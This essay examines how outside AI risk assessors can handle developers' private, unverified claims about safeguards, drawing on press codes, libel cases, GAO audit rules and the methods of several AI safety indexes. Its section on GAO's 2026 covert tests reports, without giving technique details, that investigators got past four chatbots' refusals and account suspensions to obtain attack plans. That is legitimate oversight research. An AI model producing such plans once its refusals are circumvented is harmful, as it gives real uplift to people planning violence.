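# How outside assessors of AI risk should handle developers' private claims about safeguards

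## What a private rebuttal is and why assessors receive them

Developers, the companies that train and deploy advanced AI models, publish safety policies, test results and reports on their models' risks. Outside researchers, non-profit groups and government institutes read these documents, sometimes run their own tests, and judge how well each developer manages risk. They often find that a developer has shown no evidence of a particular safeguard, which is any measure meant to lower a risk from a model. Safeguards vary widely. The February 2026 risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, later monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty programme and security for the model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

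A rebuttal is a developer's reply that disputes an assessor's finding. Assessors often ask for one. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, is a yearly scoring of what developers disclose. Before publishing the first scores in 2023, its team sent them to the companies to rebut, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). A rebuttal is private when the developer sends it in confidence. If it also comes without evidence that the assessor can check, such as a test log, it is a private assurance.

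Private assurances are hard to handle because they may well be true. An assessor who ignores one risks publishing a false statement about the developer, but accepting it means giving credit for something that nobody outside the company has seen.

### What assessors can see

Many outside assessments are desk reviews, which use only published documents. The transparency index is close to this type. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, using reports that some companies wrote for the index and information that the team gathered itself for six others. One indicator is whether the developer discloses its measures against theft of the weights. Because the index measures disclosure, a developer's silence is enough to score this indicator. Silence is harder for an assessor of risk to interpret, because a developer with excellent security and a developer with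 none may publish equally little. Some assessors supplement desk research with a company survey, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does.

Evaluators can test a released model without the developer's cooperation by sending requests and reading the answers, which they call black-box access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that as of December 2025 most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users. Some evaluators get special versions. The incidents discussed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) involved models that were deliberately run without their cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure what the models could do. Such a test gives good evidence about capability but almost none about the missing safeguards.

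A few assessors get access to a company's nonpublic information. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained further nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. In the autumn of 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. Embedded assessment goes further by giving independent evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents.

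Whether a claim is unverifiable therefore depends partly on who is assessing it. A desk reviewer can't check a statement about who can copy the weights, but an auditor with access records and staff interviews could make real progress on it. Auditors' depth of access also varies a good deal. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from a review of one system over a few weeks to continuous verification designed to detect active deception. At the lowest level, the auditor still relies on written representations from the company. They warn that an auditor at the two lower levels may catch honest errors but is less likely to catch fraud. The two higher levels were not yet feasible when they wrote.

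Reviewers with privileged access see more, but they face the same limit. Part of Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which the text only summarized. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the reviewers had seen some of this evidence through other collaborations, but had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. An assessor who calls a claim unverifiable should therefore state what access they had.

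### Five kinds of rebuttal

Replies from developers tend to run several claims together, and it helps to take them apart, because different evidence settles each one.

A factual correction is the easiest kind of private rebuttal to handle. For example, the developer may point out that the assessor overlooked a published page, misread a date or attributed one model's test results to another. Anyone can check the correction against the document, so it hardly matters that it arrived in private.

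A claim that a safeguard exists is different, since it concerns the developer's own systems. It also establishes less than it seems to, since even a short list of banned words would count as a filter. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, announced that it had deployed filters against abuse related to biological and chemical weapons. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI Lab Watch scorecard, objected that the company had explained neither what "filters" meant nor how good they were. His *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) covers four developers in this way.

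A claim that a safeguard works means both that it stops what it should when it is running and that it runs wherever it should. The second part is easy to forget. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors converse with models to produce human feedback. About 50,000 people had this access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had a model screen the affected conversations, and staff read the flagged ones that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, along with a sample of the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and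 the company judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk.

If an assessor had asked in January 2026 whether the filter existed, Anthropic could sincerely have said yes. The company's February risk report, published while the gap was still open, did not consider the feedback platforms. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. A developer's good faith is therefore a poor substitute for checking its claims, even when an assessor has no reason to doubt its sincerity.

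Other rebuttals concern what a commitment means. Anthropic's 2025 security standard does not require protection against insiders who have, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights". Anthropic added this exclusion shortly before the standard took effect, and Stein-Perlman called it dubious. The exclusion probably covers many employees, and an outside attacker can often get in by hacking one of them. A developer's reply that it meets such a standard and a critic's claim that the standard leaves the weights exposed to many insiders can both be true. Inspecting the servers would not settle this dispute, which is about what the developer promised and whether the promise was enough.

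A developer's request for secrecy limits what the assessor may do with the rest of the reply, but it does not by itself dispute the assessment. It usually comes with a claim that a safeguard exists or works.

### Reasons for secrecy

The strongest reason to keep a rebuttal private is that publishing it could help attackers. They could use a precise account of what triggers a filter to get around it, or a list of the staff who can access the weights to choose whom to bribe or hack. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Brundage and colleagues expect nonpublic information to matter more as misuse grows. Protecting trade secrets is another fair reason, since a full description of a security system may reveal how a company trains its models or arranges its computing hardware. Publishing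 also creates legal risk, because customers, regulators and plaintiffs can hold a company to the exact wording of its description of a safeguard.

These reasons justify less secrecy than developers sometimes suggest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, argues that developers can publish general details about risks without weakening security, and that only concrete vulnerabilities need careful handling. Publishing information that competitors already have does little commercial harm. The report also rejects obscurity as a way to keep AI systems secure. On this reasoning, the danger from attackers can justify hiding how a filter works, but it is hard to see how it justifies hiding that the filter exists. Anthropic, for example, has been public about having biological classifiers for more than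 a year.

Secrecy can also serve the developer alone. It can hide the fact that a safeguard is weak, unfinished or absent, and it lets the company drop the safeguard later without anyone noticing. Bommasani and colleagues cite the tobacco and energy industries as historical warnings. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade body, issued a booklet that played down climate change, six months after a Stanford engineer had warned its confidential task force that warming could halt world economic growth. The case differs from private rebuttals because the oil companies hid bad news, while a developer with a private safeguard says that it is hiding good news. But it shows that an industry may hold internal evidence on a risk and give the public a very different picture.

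Of the reasons for keeping a rebuttal private, legal exposure is the hardest to interpret. Bommasani and colleagues argue that public, independently verified information on safety would protect careful developers in court and leave those with suspect practices most vulnerable. If so, a company with something to hide has more to fear from publication. But a cautious lawyer at a well-run company may also advise saying nothing publicly, and an assessor cannot tell from an email which kind of company sent it.

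### Why the claims matter more since 2025

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it is safe despite having them. Until the spring of 2025, the leading developers made the first argument. Stein-Perlman documents that four of them switched to the second for biological weapons within about three months: Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind and xAI in August. Each accepted that its most powerful models might give substantial help to extremists, but argued that safeguards made release acceptable.

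Anthropic described its own step as a precaution. Test results had improved so much that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons, so it activated protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its report on those protections listed several ways someone might still get sustained help from the model, including new techniques for defeating the filters, misuse of exemptions for trusted users, and theft of the weights. Anthropic considered these "unlikely in light of our safeguards", which means that its safety argument now depended on the safeguards. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, recorded the same change across the industry.

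This changed what an outsider can check. Anyone with access to a model can test a claim that it lacks a dangerous capability, although testing it thoroughly takes skill. A claim that safeguards contain the capability is harder to check because it depends on facts inside the company, such as which traffic passes through the filter and who can copy the weights. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks in 2025, but outsiders had difficulty verifying the commitments in them, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, a summary of the same expert group's work. Meanwhile, the capabilities have kept growing. The Next Web notes that by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, though the company held that they fell short of a threshold it had recently rewritten.

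### Developer D

In a hypothetical case, an assessor carries out a desk review of Developer D, whose newest model may be able to help with biological weapons. The assessor finds no published evidence of two safeguards: a filter on requests about biological weapons, and protection of the model's weights against theft by insiders. The assessor sends D a draft of the review. D replies by email that both safeguards exist, and asks not to be quoted.

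In the email, D says that two safeguards exist and asks for secrecy. D has not said that either safeguard works or whom it counts as an insider, an omission that matters after the dispute over Anthropic's standard.

Outsiders can partly test the filter by opening an account, sending requests that a filter ought to stop, and recording what comes back. Developers also pay for this kind of work, as Anthropic did when it ran bug bounties against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. But the results can be ambiguous. A refusal may come from the model's own training rather than a filter, and xAI said in 2025 that its models refused almost all harmful requests even with the filters off. An answer that gets through may not mean the safeguards are ineffective. Stein-Perlman noted that xAI's model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve gas, but he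 allowed that the safeguards might be deliberately narrow and still effective. Testers also see only the public product, so they would miss a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. They may risk their accounts too, because developers' terms of service often prohibit such research, as Bommasani and colleagues point out.

Outsiders have no comparable way to test the security of the weights. When Bommasani and colleagues surveyed the question in 2025, it was unclear from outside whether leading developers used insider threat detection, strict access controls or similar measures. A well-run public product is weak evidence of weight security because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, a company may guard its public interface well while leaving its weight storage comparatively exposed. They also report that at least two leading developers have had AI research secrets stolen. An insider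 who copied D's weights could run the model with no filter at all, so even a perfect score in outside tests of the filter would provide no evidence about that route to misuse.

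## Inviting and printing a reply before publication

In the case of Developer D, the assessor sent D a draft before publishing. Journalists and government auditors have done this for decades. Their rules cover what the subject of a criticism should receive, how long it has to reply, what its reply can change and how much of the reply readers see. Few of these rules bind AI assessors, but they show where such exchanges tend to go wrong.

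### Rules for broadcasters and newspapers

The Broadcasting Code of the UK's broadcasting regulator, Ofcom (2017), treats a chance to reply as part of fairness. Under rule 7.11, broadcasters who allege wrongdoing or incompetence, or make other significant allegations, should normally give those concerned "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". If someone declines, the programme can still go ahead, but under rule 7.12 the broadcaster should make clear that the person chose not to take part, and give their explanation if leaving it out would be unfair. Under rule 7.9, whether or not anyone replies, broadcasters should take reasonable care not to present, disregard or omit material facts in a way that is unfair to a person or organisation.

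A review that concludes a developer shows no sign of guarding its weights comes close to alleging incompetence. A broadcaster making the same claim would normally have to ask the developer for a response.

Newspapers have a looser duty. Most large British publishers follow the Editors' Code, which the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces. Clause 1 calls for a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies "when reasonably called for". This mainly helps people a newspaper has already misreported, and the code contains no general duty to contact people before publication. But the same clause requires care over accuracy, and IPSO has treated failing to check a claim with its subject as a possible breach of that requirement. Channel 4, a British broadcaster, similarly warns programme makers in its guidance that inaccurate content will probably also be unfair.

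### Comment and gist in libel law

English libel law produced a fuller account of what a responsible publisher does. In *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999), Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, sued over a *Sunday Times* article that accused him of misleading his parliament. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that a newspaper could sometimes defend a statement it could not prove true, if the matter was of public interest and the paper had acted responsibly. Lord Nicholls listed ten factors to consider, including the seriousness of the allegation, the reliability of the source, the steps taken to verify the story and its urgency. The seventh is whether the paper sought comment from the person it accused, who may have "information others do not possess or have not disclosed". The eighth is whether the article included the gist of that person's side.

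The defence failed in that case largely because of the eighth factor. Reynolds had already explained himself to parliament, and the edition sold in England left out his explanation.

A request for comment matters more when the subject could know the facts. In *Jameel v Wall Street Journal Europe* (2006), the newspaper had reported that the Saudi authorities were monitoring certain companies' bank accounts at the request of the United States, and had refused to wait a day for one company's comment. The Lords still upheld its defence, and Lord Hoffmann pointed out that the company would not have known about covert monitoring and so could have added little. But a developer knows its own safeguards better than anyone, so an assessor has a much weaker excuse for not asking.

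In England and Wales, section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 replaced the *Reynolds* defence with one for publishers who can show that a statement concerned a matter of public interest and that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. Courts have no fixed list of factors to apply. They consider all the circumstances and allow for editorial judgement. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020), the Supreme Court held that it was too strong to call an invitation to comment a requirement, but it expected courts always to consider a failure to invite comment and said this might even be enough to defeat the defence. The Act also makes it harder for companies to sue by requiring them to show that the statement has caused or is likely to cause them serious financial loss.

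American law gives publishers more protection, because a prominent company suing there may have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. A bare denial from the company does little to prove that, but a reply containing evidence that the publisher then ignored could be substantial proof.

### What the subject needs to see

A request for comment catches errors only if it is specific. In November 2014 *Rolling Stone* published an account of a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity, which it retracted the following April. Sheila Coronel, Steve Coll and Derek Kravitz of Columbia Journalism School, who investigated at the magazine's request, found that the reporter had asked the fraternity's local president to comment on allegations of gang rape without giving the date or other details of the account. With those details, the fraternity could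 have replied that it had held no social event that night, and the editors would have had a reason to check.

An assessor who asks D to comment on "concerns about security" is making the same mistake. D can reply with a paragraph about how seriously it takes security, and neither side learns anything. It is better to send D the exact sentences the assessor plans to publish, a list of the documents they are based on and the date the search ended, so that D can point to a page the assessor missed. D does not need to see other developers' results or its place in a ranking, because it has no special knowledge of either and showing them mostly invites lobbying.

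The end date of the search matters because D may publish a new page after it reads the draft. That would be good, but the review should still record that the page appeared after the assessor asked. Otherwise readers would think D had been open all along.

Journalists have no standard deadline for replies. A fair period is longer for a complicated allegation and shorter when the public needs a warning quickly. Someone at a large developer has to question the security engineers and then get the lawyers to approve an answer, so two weeks seems reasonable for two findings.

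### On the record, on background and off the record

D made its claims and asked not to be quoted in the same email. By the conventions of journalism, that request came too late.

The Associated Press, a news agency, defines the terms on which sources speak to its reporters, and many others share its definitions. On the record, the reporter can publish the information and name the source. On background, the reporter can publish under conditions negotiated with the source, who usually agrees to be identified by position but not by name. Off the record, the reporter cannot publish the information, but can generally take it to other sources and try to get it on the record. Many people use these terms loosely, and some say "off the record" when they only want to keep their name out of print, so both sides should spell out what they mean.

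Background terms are a poor fit for a company's reply. If the assessor wrote that "a person familiar with D's systems" had confirmed the filter, readers would mistake D's own statement for independent corroboration. An assessor who accepts background terms from a developer should withhold only the employee's name and still attribute the statement to the company.

Confidentiality requires both sides' agreement, so they have to settle the terms first. If sources could impose terms afterwards, they could take back anything they came to regret. In March 2008 Samantha Power resigned as an adviser to Barack Obama's presidential campaign after *The Scotsman* quoted her calling Hillary Clinton "a monster". She had immediately added that the remark was off the record, but the newspaper printed it because the two sides had agreed beforehand that the interview was on the record.

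Breaking agreed terms can be expensive for a recipient. During a 1982 election campaign in Minnesota, Dan Cohen gave reporters damaging court records about a candidate in return for a promise of anonymity. Two newspapers named him anyway, and he lost his job. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that constitutional press protections did not prevent Cohen from suing over the broken promise, and he eventually recovered $200,000.

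The law can differ from the journalists' convention. English courts can impose a duty of confidence on someone who never agreed to one, if that person knew or should have known that the information was confidential. A public interest in disclosure can outweigh the duty, but an assessor would not want to rely on winning that argument. Reporting a developer's emailed statement that a filter exists is probably safe, but reporting an explanation of how the filter works might not be, even if the assessor never promised confidentiality. The simplest protection is to set out the terms in the first letter and ask D to send nothing confidential until both sides have agreed to them.

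An assessor should also consider whether to accept off-the-record information at all. Suppose D revealed in confidence that its filter did not cover one of its products. The assessor would then know of a danger but have promised not to warn anyone about it.

### What auditors do with a reply

Government auditors have to print the reply and also answer it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes the Government Auditing Standards, usually called the Yellow Book. In an audit of how well a programme performs, the auditors proceed as follows:

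1. They obtain the views of the responsible officials on the findings, conclusions and recommendations, along with any corrective action that the officials plan. They normally do so by sending a draft.
2. They include the officials' written comments in the report, either in full or in summary. If the officials comment only orally, the auditors write a summary and let the officials check it first.
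3. They evaluate any comments that conflict with the draft.
4. They change the report if the comments are valid and the officials support them with sufficient, appropriate evidence.
5. They explain their reasons in the report if they still disagree.

If the officials refuse to comment or take unreasonably long, the auditors can publish without them and note that they gave no comments.

The fourth step sets the standard for changing a finding. An official's unsupported statement appears in the report but does not change the finding, and D's email would be treated the same way.

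GAO follows the fifth step in its own audits. In a 2023 report on how federal agencies manage AI, it made recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten agreed, three partly agreed, four took no position and one disagreed. The remaining agency, the Office of Management and Budget, accepted one recommendation but disputed another, saying it had recently taken action. GAO maintained that its recommendations were warranted. The budget office's answer resembles a developer's claim to have already fixed a problem. Because GAO reported both positions, readers can look at the recent action and decide who was right.

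### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In 2026 GAO used a similar process with AI developers, which are private companies rather than the agencies it usually audits. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI. Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026.

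According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the investigators chose two scenarios with advice from experts: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, which usage statistics showed were the four most used chatbots as of April 2026. They randomly assigned each chatbot a scenario and a letter from A to D, so that the report could present results without naming the product. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

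All four chatbots produced information that someone could use to carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Two gave plans for a vehicle bomb, one for a drone attack on the grid and one for an attack on the grid with firearms, and all four named specific targets. In every test, the platform refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. In its public summary, GAO acknowledged that the information was not new. The chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

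*Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the limits of these results. GAO tested each chatbot on one scenario, and Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's work on IT and cybersecurity, said the tests were not a statistically significant sample. GAO called a plan "viable" if a person would likely be able to carry it out, but it did not test every step. Some details were wrong, including a map with roads in the wrong places. The tests are good evidence that a determined person could get past each product's safeguards in the spring of 2026, but they do not show how often such attempts succeed or which company has the best safeguards.

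GAO interviewed officials from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Its report includes a section called "Third Party Views and Our Evaluation", followed by the four companies' written comments. Anthropic's comments take up about six pages and SpaceXAI's about one. FedScoop reported that the companies generally pointed to their existing policies and noted that models make mistakes or that no technology can stop every misuse. All four also said their products had improved since the tests.

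Anthropic gave the most detailed reply that the press quoted. It disputed the comparison between the models and said that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that someone can defeat any single one. But according to Lichtenberg, it did not dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from its system. Readers can therefore see that the disagreement is about what the result means, not whether it happened. OpenAI and Google objected that GAO had tested older models. The age of the models is relevant, but tests from the spring can neither confirm nor refute a claim about the products that people use now, so someone would have to run them again.

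One company reviewed GAO's 300-plus prompts and told the agency that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh answered that GAO had still obtained the information it wanted, so the safeguards had not worked in this case. Both statements could be accurate, because the company was counting how often its safeguards held, and an attacker needs them to fail only a few times.

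GAO kept its tests secret, so the companies could not prepare for them, but it let the companies comment on the findings before publication. An AI assessor could do the same. The printed replies are less useful, though, because GAO did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan. Readers cannot match a company's comments to its product's result, so it is hard to judge whether the comments address that result. A review that names D avoids this problem.

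### Delay and influence

A company given advance notice can check facts, but it can also threaten to sue, brief friendly reporters, publish a flattering account of its own or keep asking for another week. In England it can ask a court to stop publication. Courts rarely agree when the company alleges libel and the publisher intends to defend the statement as true, but they are more likely to agree if the draft contains the company's confidential information.

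Judges have taken such worries seriously. In 2008 the *News of the World* exposed the sex life of Max Mosley, then head of world motor sport's governing body, without warning him. Mosley argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the law should force newspapers to notify people before publishing private information about them. The court rejected his argument in *Mosley v United Kingdom* (2011), partly because it feared that penalties strong enough to enforce such a duty would also deter legitimate reporting. That is a good argument against a legal duty, but it has less force against voluntary notice, because an assessor who chooses to give notice can also choose when to stop waiting.

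Federal law limits how long GAO can wait for an agency to comment on a draft report. GAO can allow more than 30 days only if the agency shows that it needs the time and that the extension is likely to make the report more accurate. GAO may not delay a report because an agency has missed the deadline. An assessor could adopt the same test and grant D an extension if D identifies a specific error and needs time to document it.

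A developer's influence on the report is harder to control. A developer that dislikes a finding may push for softer wording, and an assessor who hopes for later access or funding may give in without quite realizing it. The law also addresses this problem by requiring GAO to state in its final report any significant changes it made because of comments, and why. Readers can then judge whether the changes were due to evidence or pressure.

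D's reply can still bias the review even if the assessor publishes the changes. D will point out every mistake that makes it look bad, but it has little reason to mention where the assessor gave it too much credit. If the assessor corrects only what D raises, the review will shift in D's favour even though every correction is accurate. The assessor can ask D about excessive credit, but it would be wiser to have someone else check the favourable findings as thoroughly as D checks the critical ones.

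Even so, the case for inviting replies is strong, especially for desk reviews. One overlooked page is enough to refute a finding that a developer has published no evidence of a safeguard, and the developer is the party most likely to know where that page is. Avoiding that mistake is worth a two-week wait. The exceptions are cases where giving notice would do harm, for instance by exposing a whistleblower, or where the public needs an immediate warning. Ofcom's rule also allows for exceptions, since it applies only "normally", and Lord Nicholls accepted that contacting the subject would not always be necessary.

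### A letter to Developer D

The letter that accompanies the draft could read as follows.

> We plan to publish a review of the safeguards on your newest model on 3 February, based on documents you had published by 4 January. We attach every passage about you and a list of the documents we read. Two of our findings are critical: "We found no published evidence that D filters requests about biological weapons" and "We found no published evidence that D protects the model's weights against theft by insiders." Have we missed or misread anything? If either safeguard exists, please tell us when you introduced it, which products and internal systems it covers, and what evidence you have that it works. Please also tell us whom you count as an insider, and whether any passage gives you too much credit. We do not need details that would help someone get around a safeguard. Please reply by 22 January.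 We will allow more time if you identify a specific error and need to document it. If we hear nothing, we will publish on schedule and say that you did not reply. We will correct any error you show us and list each change to a finding with our reason for making it, but we will not negotiate our conclusions. We will print up to 500 words of your reply in full. If it is longer, we will print a summary and let you check it for accuracy first. Where we disagree with you, we will explain why. Your reply will be on the record and attributed to D. If you want to tell us something in confidence, please write first to propose terms, without including the information. A request for confidentiality does not bind us until we agree to it in writing.

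D's email answers almost none of these questions. The terms of the letter allow the assessor to quote it, but a second message would take little effort and might get a better answer. The assessor could offer to print one sentence, "D told us that both safeguards exist but provided no evidence", and ask whether D wants to add anything. If D objects to that sentence, the assessor has to decide whether to print it anyway, as the letter allows, or to print only that D replied and declined to comment for publication. The two findings remain accurate either way, because they concern what D has published.

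## Whether a private claim counts towards a score

If the review only describes Developer D's safeguards, the assessor can simply print D's reply. But many reviews also give grades, and then the assessor has to decide whether D's email earns any points. Three organisations that rate AI companies have handled such claims differently, and their choices affect which companies rank higher.

### Survey answers that everyone can read

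The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, which range from risk assessment to governance. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June 2026. In April it emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions (34 by the questionnaire's count) about things they rarely publish, such as their arrangements with outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

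The survey does not accept private assurances. The institute prints all the answers in full, so it asks companies not to send anything confidential. A company can describe a private document, but the description becomes public. D's email would therefore not count, though the graders would see the same two sentences if they were entered in the survey.

Those people are seven outside experts. The institute gives them grading sheets that set out the evidence on each company and highlight what came from the survey. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, then assigns letter grades to whole domains. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so a reader cannot tell how much any one survey answer affected a grade.

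The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also does not try to assess how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights, because they rarely publish that information. D's protection against insiders would be hard to grade even if D described it in the survey.

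In the previous survey, for the Winter 2025 edition, for example, xAI reported that it had commissioned external safety tests of its Grok 4 model, but it did not name the testers. According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet, xAI did say that the testers could use a version of the model without filters or training to refuse harmful requests, that at least one had access for more than five weeks, and that they could publish their findings after the company had reviewed them. All of this may be true, but nobody can check it with the testers without knowing who they are.

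xAI received a D for risk assessment in that edition. So did Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, although the grading sheet listed no external testing for any of them. The domain has six indicators, so the equal grades don't prove that the experts ignored xAI's claim, but it clearly didn't lift xAI above companies that had claimed nothing. Google DeepMind did not name its testers individually that winter either. In the summer 2026 survey it named three of them: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. An assessor can now write to those three and ask what they did.

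The winter survey also asked whether companies had whistleblowing policies. In the answers printed by the Future of Life Institute, xAI and Anthropic both said they had one but kept it private. xAI gave no reason, while Anthropic expected to share more soon. Z.ai preferred not to answer. The institute's main report listed Anthropic's answers, and its promise of a public version, as progress, which gave the company some credit for a document no outsider had read. Anthropic did follow through, and by the following summer it had published its policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework, though it still had a broader whistleblowing policy that it described as internal. Meta, which had not answered the winter survey, reported in the summer that it had a non-public policy, with a summary in its public code of conduct.

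xAI's answers to the follow-up questions were more revealing than its answer to the first. It said that its private policy covered violations of laws and regulations, but it did not tick violations of its own safety framework or pressure to suppress safety concerns. It reported no deadlines for handling complaints and no specific forms of retaliation that the policy explicitly prohibited. These answers are fairly easy to believe because they make xAI look bad. More flattering answers would have carried some risk, since any employee with a copy of the policy could have contradicted them. An assessor who asks D only whether a safeguard exists loses both of these reasons to believe the answer.

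### Publishing as the price of a point

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a stricter rule and gives points only for information that is public or becomes public through the index. Its team explained in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that it wants developers to share more information. A company scores either zero or one on each of the 100 indicators.

For the 2023 edition, the team searched for public information on ten companies, scored them on that alone, and gave them two weeks to contest their scores. A company could gain a point by pointing the team to a public page it had missed, but not by describing an unpublished practice in an email. The average score was 37 out of 100.

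The team changed the procedure the next year. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to write reports covering all 100 indicators. Companies could include facts they had never published, but the team would then publish the reports. Fourteen of the 19 developers the team contacted took part. They could contest their scores over several weeks of emails and video calls, and they approved the final reports before publication.

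Companies now had an easy way to make private claims public, and many did. The average developer released new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. AI21 Labs and Writer, for example, disclosed the carbon emissions from building their models. The average score rose to 58, but would have been about 44 without the new information. The process therefore accounts for most of the improvement, though the mix of companies had also changed.

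In 2025 only seven of the 13 companies wrote reports, but all 13 received their draft scores and had a week to give a first response. Wan and colleagues report that companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. That figure isn't comparable with the 16.6 from 2024, because it includes corrections about information that was already public. After the companies saw the drafts, scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average of 40.69.

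Some of those points probably corrected the team's own oversights. For the six companies that did not write reports, the team ran an AI agent alongside its own search. On average, the agent found relevant material that the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the humans found material that the agent had missed on eight. The searchers were experienced researchers following a set procedure, so an assessor working alone on D will probably miss pages too.

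The 2025 results also show that the rule can lead companies to disclose information about security. Sixteen companies had voluntarily committed to the Biden administration to protect their models' weights, among other things. An earlier study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that the index prompted. The two groups of companies differ, so the numbers don't measure the size of the change. But the eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The team believes that companies can give the level of detail the index requires with little or no harm to security.

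Eight companies published a list of the safeguards they had added to their models after the main training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how effective such safeguards were. The index gives separate points for the two disclosures. An assessor who gave D a single point for "has a filter" would lose that distinction.

A company usually gets no credit for explaining why it keeps information secret. On 27 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary, and it received no credit for saying so. The one exception is when a contract forbids disclosure. The team then generally gives the company the point, as long as the company is clear about the obligation. D could not use this exception merely because it prefers to keep its security arrangements private.

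### Zero for what a document omits

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, looks at even less evidence. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They gave each framework a percentage on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with 10% for a passing reference and 25% for a partial treatment. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Overall scores in the December 2025 study ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

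Under these rules D would get no credit for its email, or for a filter it described on its blog but left out of its framework. That seems harsh, and in 2024 SaferAI counted all of a company's public documents. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the evidence for several reasons. A framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company tried once. For instance, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended exercises in attacking its own models, and if its current framework doesn't mention them, an outsider can't tell whether they continue. Large companies also publish much more than small ones, so a wider search could be biased in their favour.

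This choice affects the rankings. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment of company frameworks, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. On the AI Lab Watch scorecard, which covers a wider range of safety practices, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary phrases. Both rankings may be accurate, since they are based on different evidence.

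Companies do not seem to have had a chance to comment before publication. Stelling and colleagues say that two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them, but they mention no stage for company replies. With only one document per company to read, researchers are less likely to miss a page, but they can still misread a passage. Some companies might also have wanted to comment because SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection. They also give quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can at least dispute a particular score after publication.

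Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a company that has strong practices but documents them poorly. They argue that their criteria cover things a company ought to document publicly, so a low score still reflects on its accountability. They may also overrate companies that write good commitments and ignore them. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the document in which developers usually publish them.

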